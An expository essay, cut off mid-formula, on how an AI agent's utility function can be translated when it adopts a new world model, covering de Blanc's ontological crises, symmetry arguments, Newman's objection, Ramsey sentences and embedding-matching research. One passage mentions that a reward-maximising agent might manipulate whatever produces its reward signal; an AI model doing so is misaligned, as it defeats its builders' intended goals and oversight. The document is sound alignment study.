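# Whether an agent's actions, body and position fix how its values translate into a new model of the world

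## What must an agent translate when its model of the world changes?

An ontology shift occurs when an agent that plans using a model of the world replaces that model with another. "Ontology" has a narrower sense here than in metaphysics, meaning the set of states or things the agent uses to model its surroundings, such as atoms in motion or squares on a board. If the agent's goals refer to those states and its new model has different ones, the goals refer to nothing in the new model until they are translated.

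*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) called this problem an ontological crisis. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) credits de Blanc with introducing it and calls it ontology identification. The difficulty is partly the philosophical question of what makes something in the new model the same thing the agent cared about before. It is also partly mathematical, because two models can match each other's structure in more than one way. The signals the agent can send and receive, its body and its position might then determine which match to use.

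### Utility functions and the states they score

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) defines an agent as a goal-oriented autonomous system that operates in an environment and can change some of that environment's properties. Researchers usually write an agent's goal as a utility function, u: S → ℝ, which assigns a number to each state in a set S of possible states. A rational agent that is unsure where its actions will lead picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible states' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, a heating controller might recognise three states, cold, mild and hot, with utilities of 0, 1 and 0. Opening a valve that leads to mild with probability 0.7 then has an expected utility of 0.7.

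Everything in that calculation depends on S. If the controller switches to a better model, whose states are combinations of air pressures and wall temperatures at forty points, u is undefined on all of the new states because it assigns scores only to the states in S. The new model is not at fault, and the agent may still value the same things as before.

De Blanc illustrates this with an agent that uses classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state in a model made of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Soares describes how an agent might behave if nobody had planned for such a change. Programmers want a system to make diamond, so they write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in its world model, and they score outcomes by the number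 of carbon atoms bonded to four others. Later the system develops a nuclear model, whose basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no carbon in it. Every outcome in the new model gets the same score, so the system's behaviour depends on the tiny probability it still gives to worlds where carbon atoms are basic.

A chemist can tell that a nucleus with six protons is the nucleus of a carbon atom, but that answers only one case, and a programmer who cannot foresee the next model needs a general procedure. Some things in the old model also have no counterpart in the new one. The essay *The Pointers Problem* points out that human values concern latent states (states that a model posits but the agent does not observe directly), and that some of these may match nothing in reality. For example, a person can want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no better model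 of the world will contain them. It is easier to overlook the opposite problem, in which several things in the new model correspond equally well to one thing in the old model.

An agent has nothing to translate if its goal is defined over its own sensory inputs, because these keep their form whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, for example, always maximises the values arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, a reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. He therefore keeps goals about the world, which have to be translated.

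### A map from new states to old ones

His proposal leaves the old utility function U unchanged and builds a translation, a map φ from the new ontology O₁ back to the old one, O₀. U assigns a number to each state of O₀, and φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, so the composition U∘φ assigns a number to each state of O₁. To score a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and looks up its score. The essay *how are you dealing with ontology identification* uses the same composition to apply a human's utility function to the states of an AI's model.

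Often no single old state is the right counterpart of a new state, so φ is stochastic and maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. As a matrix, φ has one row per old state and one column per new state, and each column sums to 1. The score of a new state is then the expected score of the old states under its distribution.

Any φ yields some utility function, but if φ maps every new state to the same old state, the agent does not care what happens. The aim is a value-preserving translation, under which the agent still values what it valued before, but that description is not something an algorithm can compute. De Blanc instead computes how well two models fit together, which requires models of a specific kind.

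He uses finite state models. Such a model has a finite number n of hidden states. On each time step three things happen:

1. The agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "left".
2. The model enters a hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and on the previous state.
3. The model emits a sensor symbol, which the agent receives, with probabilities that depend only on the state just entered.

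A model with n states, m motor symbols and s sensor symbols consists of m transition matrices of size n × n and one output matrix of size s × n. Each column of Tˣ, the transition matrix for action x, lists where x may lead from one particular state. Each column of the output matrix A lists what the agent may sense in one particular state. Subscripts distinguish the two ontologies, so T₀ˣ belongs to the old model and T₁ˣ to the new.

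De Blanc's conditions on φ use the idea of an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between the parts of two structures that preserves all their relations. Suppose two maps show the same tram line, and one names its three stops A, B and C while the other numbers them 1, 2 and 3. Matching A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3 is an isomorphism, because neighbouring stops stay neighbours. De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states; that φ be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic; and that it be nearly an isomorphism if they are nearly isomorphic. The last condition matters most in practice. He argues that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and they should resemble each other.

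To measure "nearly", he introduces a second map from O₀ to O₁, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows the notion of bisimulation from computer science, in the sense that each model can stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one with φ, apply action x there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for x directly. The same should hold in the other direction. The sensory predictions should agree too: A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the sum

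Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms, but those products are not defined in general, because A₀ and A₁ have a row for each sensor symbol, not each state. The terms above follow his verbal description.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when the two are identical. When the true outcome is certain, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gave to that outcome.

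In an online discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while many hard philosophical questions about ontologies remained open. Another asked why anyone should choose this divergence, since it is not symmetric. The asymmetry is useful, though. De Blanc treats the models' own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations. If he had swapped them in a deterministic model, any translation that put even a little probability on wrong outcomes would have received an infinite penalty, and a search could not have told good attempts from bad. He himself calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

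### The corridor that turns out to be longer

His test case is small. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. (It could find this out by walking: three steps right from the left end should have brought it to the right end, and did not.)

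De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the sum. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and he reported the best result from ten runs. The table shows the φ from that run, with the utilities it produces in the last row.

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
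|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility U∘φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the old model maps to the corresponding end of the new one, and the extra middle location counts as roughly half of each old middle location. The agent still wants to stand at the right end.

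The fit is worse in the middle than the table suggests. In the new model, the action "left" always leads from location 3, the middle one, to location 2. When the same move is translated through the old model, φ splits location 3 almost evenly between old 2 and old 3, the move takes these to old 1 and old 2, and φ⁻¹ sends old 2 to new 2 with probability 0.715. The correct result therefore gets a probability of only 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.355, which is a log loss of about 1.04 (using natural logarithms). De Blanc observes that translating into the old model and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true at the two ends, but the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

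None of this affects the utility, because the middle locations all score 0. But he also mentions, as a stretch, that the agent might want to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought. This is less odd than it sounds, because the valued location in the old model was both the right end and the place three steps from the left end, and in the new model these are different locations. An agent that had valued the location for its distance from the left end should now prefer location 4. The old utility function gave the same scores in either case, so we can't tell from it which description mattered.

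### The labels that stay the same

De Blanc's assumption that the motor and sensor alphabets are "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment" deserves more attention than the one sentence he gives it. He does not consider models with different alphabets, and he leaves the replacement of sensors or motors to others. The method therefore depends on the names of the signals, though not on the names of the states. "Left" is the same signal in both models, so the sum compares T₀ᴸ only with T₁ᴸ, never with T₁ᴿ.

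An anchor is anything that stays fixed in this way across an ontology shift. The motor symbol "left" is an anchor because the agent sends the same signal down the same wire before and after it learns the corridor's true length.

The assumption is easy to see in a more general formalism. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies input-output models called transducers, using maps between them that have separate parts for states, outputs and actions. In a special case called a reduction, the parts for outputs and actions are identity maps, so every signal stays the same. De Blanc's φ is only approximately a reduction, because a reduction leaves all predictions about signals unchanged and the two corridor models make different predictions.

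Anchors also matter in work that looks quite different. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose models give the same probabilities to some observable variables but explain them by different latent ones. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's may be. Suppose that in each model the latent variable accounts for all the dependence between two observables. Then the first agent can be sure exactly when it could also work out its own latent variable from either observable alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Separate chunks of the gas share one temperature, and given that temperature their details are independent. An agent that cares about keeping a certain temperature may therefore have better prospects of translating its values than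 one that cares about a particular atom. But the theorem assumes that the two agents agree about the observables and about how to divide them up.

In the corridor, the fixed sensor labels are enough to translate the utility correctly. Only one location in each model gives the reading "right end". The term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is zero only if φ sends each new location to old locations with the same reading, and any such φ sends the new right end, and no other new location, to the old right end. This determines the utility without the transition matrices, because the agent's goal happened to coincide with something it could sense.

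The labels matter because of symmetries. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself, a relabelling that preserves all its internal relations. On the tram map, swapping A with C and leaving B in place is an automorphism if the map records only which stops are neighbours. A bare row of four locations also has one, the flip that swaps the two ends with each other and the two middle locations with each other. A symmetry-breaker is a fact that an automorphism would change, which rules that automorphism out. In the corridor, the reading "right end" is a symmetry-breaker because the flip would move it to the left end. If neither readings nor actions are labelled, the mirror image of de Blanc's φ fits the two corridors exactly as well as the original but sends the agent to the opposite end.

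## Why does the structure of the world alone leave rival translations?

If the old model has a symmetry, such as the corridor's mirror symmetry, an agent can take any translation, apply the symmetry afterwards, and get a second translation that fits exactly as well.

An automorphism σ of the old model O₀ maps its states to one another and preserves every relation between them. If φ translates states of the new model O₁ into states of O₀, then so does σ∘φ, and any test that depends only on relations gives both translations the same result. For example, a test might check whether a translation sends neighbouring new states to neighbouring old ones. Since φ(x) and φ(y) are neighbours exactly when σ(φ(x)) and σ(φ(y)) are, φ and σ∘φ either both pass or both fail.

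The result is the same for De Blanc's sum, which measures degrees of fit. Let P be the matrix that permutes the old states according to σ. If σ is an automorphism, then PT₀ˣP⁻¹ = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀P = A₀. Suppose we replace φ with Pφ, and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹P⁻¹. The first term of the sum then contains φ⁻¹P⁻¹T₀ˣPφ, which equals the original φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and the second contains A₀Pφ, which equals A₀φ. In the last two terms, P reorders both of the compared matrices in the same way, so the divergence between them does not change. The sum is therefore identical for both translations, and minimising it gives no reason to prefer one.

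Whether this matters for the agent's values depends on its utility function U. A new state x scores U(φ(x)) under the first translation and U(σ(φ(x))) under the second. If φ reaches every old state, these scores agree everywhere only if U(σ(s)) = U(s) for every old state s. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but the two translations never differ only in this way. Because σ shuffles the old states, the highest and lowest scores stay the same, and unless U is constant, the only rescaling that keeps both is the one that changes nothing. So a symmetry gives the agent different preferences unless it leaves U unchanged. Flipping a corridor end to end, for example, changes the preferences of an agent that wants to stand at the right end, but not those of an agent that wants to stand at either end.

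### A ring of twelve rooms

Suppose an agent's model contains twelve identical rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 11, each with a doorway to the room on either side. The agent assigns a utility of 1 to being in room 0 and 0 to being in any other room. It then adopts a new model that also has twelve rooms in a ring but describes them by the positions of their walls, and the old numbers do not carry over. For now, the agent can use only information about which rooms adjoin which.

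Of the 12! = 479,001,600 one-to-one maps from the new rooms to the old ones, only 24 preserve adjacency. Such a map can send one new room to any of the twelve old rooms, and must then send that room's neighbour to one of the two rooms beside it. These 12 × 2 choices determine the whole map, because each further room has only one place left next to the last. The 24 maps differ only by rotations and reflections of the ring, which are its automorphisms. In general, if φ and ψ are isomorphisms from the new model to the old, then undoing φ and applying ψ gives an automorphism of the old model, so there are as many structure-preserving translations as automorphisms.

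Structure rules out all but one in about 20 million maps. But the 24 that remain place the valued room in each of the twelve possible positions twice, so the agent has learned nothing about which room to value. The table shows better and worse results for other goals.

| What the agent values | Symmetries that leave its utilities unchanged | Rival utility functions in the new model |
|---|---|---|
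| Every room equally | 24 | 1 |
| Every second room | 12 | 2 |
| Two opposite rooms | 4 | 6 |
| One room | 2 | 12 |
| Rooms 0, 1 and 3 | 1 | 24 |

The two numbers in a row always multiply to 24. The more symmetric the goal, the fewer ways it can go wrong.

If an agent gave all 24 translations equal weight instead of choosing one, each new room would correspond to each old room with probability 1/12. Every room would then score 1/12, so the agent would have no reason to go anywhere.

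The ring also shows a conflict between two of de Blanc's conditions, that φ depend only on structure and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. If φ depends only on structure, then renaming the old states must rename φ's outputs in the same way. When the renaming is an automorphism σ, the model is unchanged, so φ and σ∘φ must be the same map. An isomorphism can satisfy this only if σ leaves every state in place. In the ring, the only map that depends only on structure is the useless average, which is not an isomorphism. De Blanc's search avoids the conflict in practice because it starts from random values, which determine which of the equally good answers it finds.

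### When even the relations are open to reinterpretation

In the ring, the agent at least knows which relation to preserve. Two well-known philosophical arguments concern a worse case, in which nothing determines which relation to preserve.

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can infer the structure of the physical world from their perceptions but cannot know its intrinsic character. For Russell, a relation's structure is what it shares with every relation isomorphic to it. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this leaves almost nothing to know. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the theorem behind the objection. Given any structure and any set with at least as many members, one can pair each member of the structure with a different member of the set. One can then define a relation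 on the set that holds between two members exactly when the original relation holds between their partners. This new relation has the original structure. Claiming that some relation in the world has a given structure therefore amounts to claiming only that the world contains enough things.

The same construction works on the rooms. For any of the 479,001,600 maps, we can call two new rooms "adjacent*" if the map sends them to adjoining old rooms. The map then preserves adjacency*. There are 19,958,400 such relations, one for each way of arranging twelve rooms in a ring, and each has 24 maps that preserve it. Multiplying the two numbers gives 12!, the total number of maps. The large factor comes from not knowing which relation is meant, and the factor of 24 comes from the symmetry that remains once the relation is known.

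Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, makes a related distinction between two readings of Newman. On the first, a structural theory is only the claim that some suitable relations exist, which reduces to a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, it describes a structure up to isomorphism, which gives substantial knowledge of how objects are related but not of which object is which. The second reading is close to the situation of the agent in the ring.

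According to Votsis, Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, although Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of that letter. Votsis thinks the charge of triviality is overstated. We can work out that 133 and 123 make 256 without evidence, but we still learn something about two piles of objects when we count them and find 256. Likewise, we learn something when we discover by observation which structure a physical system has. That seems right, but it doesn't help with translation, and Votsis accepts that structure cannot single out one set of relations.

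Hilary Putnam later applied a similar idea to language. Any permutation of all the objects in the world gives a way to reinterpret every word, so that "cat", for example, applies to whatever the permutation puts in place of cats. Each sentence keeps its truth value, because the substitutes stand in the substituted relations exactly when the originals stood in the original ones. In PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, a summary by the philosopher Tim Button, "cat" ends up applying to cherries. Putnam let the permutation vary from one possible world to another, so a reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. Button explains that Putnam meant the argument to refute metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is entirely independent of how anyone describes it, and did not conclude that nobody can refer to cats.

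David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. Some properties and relations are more natural than others, meaning that they mark genuine similarities between things, and a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use reasonably well. Cats, for example, resemble each other in ways that a scattered collection of substitutes does not. Putnam had already argued that proposals of this kind are "just more theory" and equally open to reinterpretation. In 1928, Newman had considered the similar idea that some relations are more important than others, but he thought it absurd to count importance among "the prime unanalyzable qualities of the constituents of the world", which is in effect what Lewis does with naturalness. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024), in *Symmetries and Representation*, call Lewis's assumption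 about naturalness controversial, but they think his wider approach, which ranks interpretations by how well they fit both use and the world, is worth keeping without it.

If Lewis is right, the large factor disappears, because sharing a doorway is a natural relation and adjacency*, which usually links rooms on opposite sides of the building for no reason, is not. But the 24 translations remain. A rotation or reflection maps the relation of sharing a doorway to itself, so all 24 use the same relation and none can be more natural than another. The rooms are also identical, so no room is a more natural candidate than the rest.

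After an ontology shift, naturalness could still help the agent choose which relation in the new model to compare with the old one. There may be several candidates, such as sharing a doorway, a wall or a water pipe. But if the chosen relation has a symmetry, naturalness doesn't help the agent choose between the translations that symmetry allows.

### How common are symmetries?

Most structures are far less symmetric than a ring-shaped building. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. In *Asymmetric Graphs*, Erdös and Rényi (1963) studied graphs in which a fair coin toss for each pair of vertices decides whether to join them. They proved that the chance of any symmetry, apart from the trivial one that leaves every vertex in place, tends to zero as the number of vertices grows.

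The simplest kind of symmetry swaps two vertices and leaves the rest alone. The swap preserves the graph only if every other vertex is joined to both or to neither. In a random graph with n vertices, the probability of this is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻². Fifty vertices form 1,225 pairs, so the chance that any swap works is at most about 4 in a trillion. Permutations that move more vertices must satisfy more such conditions, but there are also far more of them. Most of the proof goes into showing that the extra conditions outweigh the larger number of permutations.

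If world models resembled these graphs, an agent could usually recover the one correct translation from structure alone, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do. One is that they may have too few connections. *Robustness of graph properties* (2016) states that a random graph is almost certainly asymmetric once the probability of an edge exceeds roughly log n / n, which is about seven neighbours per room in a building of 1,000 rooms. With many fewer, some rooms have no doorways, and the agent can swap any two of those. Unlike random graphs above this threshold, almost all large trees (graphs without loops) are symmetric, because somewhere two end points attach to the same point.

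Small, orderly structures are usually symmetric too. Suppose a builder adds six passages across the ring of twelve rooms, giving each room one new neighbour. The result is a cubic Hamiltonian graph. Brewer, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Infinite Families of Asymmetric Graphs*, report that only 5 of the 80 such graphs with twelve vertices are asymmetric, and that none with ten or fewer are.

Physical laws give a further reason. A few laws generate all the transitions in a world model, so the transitions are not independently random. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez define a symmetry of a physical theory as an invertible transformation between its models that preserves the laws. Their standard example is a train cabin, where everything behaves the same whether the train is standing still or moving uniformly. A model that covers every possible arrangement of its contents inherits such symmetries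 even if the actual arrangement is irregular. Swapping any two identical objects is also a symmetry of such a model.

Infinite models give the opposite result. Erdös and Rényi showed that a random graph with infinitely many vertices is symmetric with probability 1. Cameron (2026) explains in *Around homogeneity* that the coin tosses almost surely produce one particular graph, and that any match between two of its finite parts extends to a symmetry of the whole graph. So for any two vertices, some symmetry takes one to the other, as in the ring.

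### Matching learned representations without labels

Neural networks offer a more direct test because their representations come from real data. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a piece of text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Different networks assign quite different lists to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, asked whether one network's embeddings could be translated into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

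Their method, vec2vec, trains on two separate collections of a million short texts, one for each network. It maps embeddings from each network's space into a shared space and out again. Training rewards translations that look like real embeddings from the target network, that return to their starting point after a round trip, and that preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. Across five text models, in every direction between them, a translated embedding landed closer to its correct counterpart than to any of 8,191 others between 82% and 100% of the time. For one pair the rate was 91%, and it fell to zero when the researchers dropped either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement.

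*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results, 96% to 100%, with a nearly rigid rotation of one space onto the other. The first step closely resembles the room problem. Dar groups each network's embeddings into 20 clusters, measures how similar the clusters are to one another, and looks for the pairing that best lines up the two tables of similarities. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings, but thirty rough attempts, pooled and then refined, are usually enough. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

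This is strong evidence that the structure of meaning in English text has few symmetries, or at least few that survive in these networks. But both collections came from the same source, so the methods could also exploit how often different kinds of text occur. When Jha and colleagues applied their trained translators to medical records, the success rate for some pairs fell to 1%. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unreliable. For two unrelated text models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% within a fixed amount of training, compared with 14 of 15 for two related ones. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but an agent translating its own values has no known correct translation to help it identify the best run.

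Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match images to words using only the distances between images and the distances between words, since cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both. This worked for many sets of categories, but accuracy varied greatly between sets, and a useful match was not guaranteed for an arbitrary set. High average accuracy may not be enough for an agent that values one particular thing, because even if 98% of matches are correct, that thing may be among the other 2%.

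### Symmetries that are only approximate

A structure can be nearly symmetric even if it has no exact symmetry. If σ changes only a few of the old model's relations, σ∘φ fits almost as well as φ, and small errors in either model can make σ∘φ fit better.

Scattered errors are very unlikely to make a large random graph symmetric, even though a small number of well-placed changes can. Erdös and Rényi proved that any graph of n vertices can be made symmetric by changing at most (n − 1)/2 edges, and that most large graphs need nearly that many changes. For 1,000 vertices this is about 500 changes among 499,500 pairs, or one pair in a thousand. But the changes have to fall on the right pairs. Two typical vertices differ in their connections to about 500 others, and scattered errors will almost never hide a difference that large.

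An orderly world with one small irregularity is much more dangerous. Suppose the doorway between rooms 11 and 0 of the ring is blocked, so the rooms form a row. The flip is then the only remaining symmetry, which leaves the agent with two translations. Suppose also that the agent's new model, built from limited experience, misses this blockage and wrongly records one three doorways further round. The translation that shifts every room by three places then fits the two models perfectly, while the correct translation has two mismatches. A better search algorithm would only find the wrong translation more reliably, so the agent would have to go back and try the doors.

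## How much do fixed observation channels settle?

Suppose room 3 of the ring has a red door, visible only from inside that room. The agent's camera reads "red" there and "plain" in the other eleven rooms, and both readings keep their meaning when the agent changes models. For now the agent only watches, while a trolley carries it at each step into one of the two adjoining rooms with equal probability.

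A translation must now send the new room with the reading "red" to old room 3. Only two of the 24 translations that preserve adjacency do so. They differ by the reflection that keeps room 3 and the opposite room, 9, in place and swaps room 2 with 4, room 1 with 5 and so on. The red door therefore reduces the 24 symmetries to two, the identity and this reflection.

Whether that is enough depends on the goal. The agent wanted to be in room 0, which the reflection swaps with room 6, so it now knows that the valued room is three doorways from the red door, but not on which side. If it had valued room 3, room 9 or every second room, the red door would have been enough to identify what it valued.

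Watching for longer doesn't help, because every route has a mirror image that is equally likely and gives the same readings, so no record can favour one route over its mirror image. The agent can still learn a good deal about the ring from its readings, since the red door appears once every twelve steps on average. Adding a blue door would rule out the reflection unless it were in room 3 or room 9. Adding a second red door in room 5 would only replace one reflection with another, because the reflection through room 4 swaps the two red doors. A trolley that favoured one direction would also be enough, because both models would include the drift and the reflection would reverse it.

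### Ramsey sentences

In this example the agent already knew which relation in its new model was adjacency. Philosophers of science have studied the harder case, in which only the observations have a fixed meaning, because scientific revolutions are ontology shifts too. Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall concluded in 1989 that we should be structural realists, who believe successful theories' descriptions of the structure of the unobserved world but not of its nature.

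Many structural realists use a theory's Ramsey sentence, a device Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929, to state exactly what the theory claims about structure. The Ramsey sentence keeps every word for something observable and replaces every theoretical word with "some property" or "some relation". Frigg and Votsis (2011) give the example of a theory on which, if something is a radium atom and decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Replacing "radium" and "decays" but keeping "clicks", with its usual meaning, gives the Ramsey sentence that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, the Geiger counter clicks.

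Fixing only the observable terms sometimes leaves very little of what a theory claims about unobservables. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, considers a theory of the form "every F is T, and every T is K", where only F and K are observable. For instance, everything that glows is radioactive, and everything radioactive fogs film. The Ramsey sentence requires some property that all glowing things have and that only film-fogging things have. If everything that glows fogs film, then glowing is itself such a property. The Ramsey sentence therefore amounts to the claim that everything that glows fogs film, with no further content about radioactivity.

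William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that something similar is true of theories in general. Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved a careful version of their result. A model, in the logician's sense he uses, is a collection of objects and relations that makes the theory true. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

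1. The observable part of the model is isomorphic to the observable part of the world.
2. The model has as many unobservable objects as the world does.

The proof that these conditions are enough uses Newman's construction again. It pairs the model's observable objects with the real ones according to the isomorphism, but pairs the unobservable ones arbitrarily, so the Ramsey sentence does not determine which unobservable object is which.

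Demopoulos and Friedman required only that all of a theory's observational consequences be true, which is not quite enough to make its Ramsey sentence true. Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, gives a counterexample that treats the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... as observable. The theory adds a hidden property that 0 has, that n + 1 has whenever n does, and that some number lacks. No property of the actual numbers meets all three conditions, so the Ramsey sentence is false. Yet the theory has no false consequences about the numbers alone, because ruling out a number that lacks the property would take infinitely many steps. Such cases require infinitely many objects, so they don't affect finite models like de Blanc's.

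In the ring, suppose that "red" is the only observational word and that adjacency is theoretical. The Ramsey sentence of the agent's model is then that exactly one of twelve rooms has a red door and that some relation arranges the rooms in a ring. This is true of any twelve rooms of which exactly one has a red door, even if they are stacked in a tower. Of the 12! one-to-one maps between new and old rooms, 11!, or 39,916,800, respect the red door. These maps produce 19,958,400 candidate relations, as many as all 12! maps do. The red door only reduces the symmetries of each candidate, and so the number of maps that produce it, from 24 to 2.

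### The structural realists' replies

Worrall has summarised the objection as the charge that a Ramsey sentence has almost no content beyond the claim that the world contains enough objects. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland replies that this is a misreading and contradicts the theorem, since the theory must also fit the observations. His complaint is that structural realism becomes nearly the same as constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what can be observed. Structural realists wanted to believe more than that, but by the theorem the only further claim they are left with is about how many objects there are.

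Zahar replies that Russell went wrong by leaving observational terms out of his structural description of the world. If those terms stay in, with meanings fixed in advance, a Ramsey sentence can be false. A single glowing object that failed to fog film would refute the one above. The Ramsey sentence also covers cases nobody has examined, so it goes beyond any list of observed facts. Frigg and Votsis answer that constructive empiricists can also believe generalisations about observable things, and that the dispute is about things nobody can observe. They seem to be right about the dispute, but Zahar's point is important for an agent because it explains why the red door could rule out 22 translations.

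A more promising reply appeals to relations that hold among both observed and unobserved things. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) uses the example of "part of". A thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are part of the thumb, and molecules are part of the blood cells. Ketland's theorem had treated these as three separate relations, which he admits is artificial. Pierre Cruse objected that "part of" is a single relation whose meaning we know from observable cases, so the Ramsey sentence should keep it. Ketland replies that keeping it achieves little, because claims about purely theoretical relations among unobserved things still reduce to claims about how many objects there are.

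Cruse's proposal would still settle most of the ambiguity for the agent in the ring, though. If the agent's camera shows some of the doorways, and "sharing a doorway" means the same for rooms it has never seen, then the agent knows which of the 19,958,400 relations is adjacency, and only the reflection is left undetermined. The proposal would not help in this way if an agent's values depended on a relation that never shows up in its readings.

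Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested adding terms such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of theories, so that a Ramsey sentence would require its relations to obey laws. Frigg and Votsis think it is unclear how to justify treating such terms as basic. Ketland thinks the only solution is to count only natural relations, as Lewis did in his reply to Putnam. In *Ramsey equivalence* (2017), Dewar argues that even this restriction would not make the Ramsey sentence a plausible account of a theory's structural content.

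Worrall's own, more radical solution is to give up the idea that each term in a theory must refer to a separate item in the world. He holds that the theory may reflect reality only as a whole. A physicist might be able to accept that, but it doesn't work for an agent whose utility function scores one particular room, because the function has to refer to that room.

### Why watching does not reveal latent states

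Machine learning has a continuous version of the same problem. Suppose a camera films a robot arm, and a neural network has to infer the joint angles from the images. Each image is x = g(z), where z stands for the latent quantities, here the angles, and g is an unknown nonlinear function. The latents are identifiable if the data determine them up to a stated class of transformations, such as changes of sign.

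Without further assumptions, the latents are not identifiable. Replacing z with T(z), for any invertible transformation T, and g with a function that undoes T before applying g, leaves the images exactly the same. Requiring the latents to be statistically independent of one another excludes most such transformations when g is linear, unless the latents are Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve). Independence is not enough when g is nonlinear, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). Georges Darmois showed in 1952 how to construct independent variables from any data.

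For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so height and percentile are independent, and together they determine the original data. Keeping weight and replacing height instead gives a different pair of independent variables. The data give no reason to prefer either pair, and neither pair has to be related to the causes of height and weight. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that there are infinitely many solutions, and according to *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), these are not trivially related to one another.

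*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits recent successes to giving the learner auxiliary variables, such as labels that carry information about the latents. A passive observer may have no labels, but it can see the order in which images appear.

### The LeJEPA theorem

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) shows how much fixed observation channels can settle. LeJEPA is a method for training a network on pairs of related images, such as consecutive frames of a video. The network turns each image into a list of N numbers, its embedding. One term in the training objective pulls the embeddings of each pair together. A second term makes the embeddings as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by giving every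 image the same embedding.

The theorem assumes that the world has N latents, that they are independent and Gaussian, and that from one frame to the next they change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

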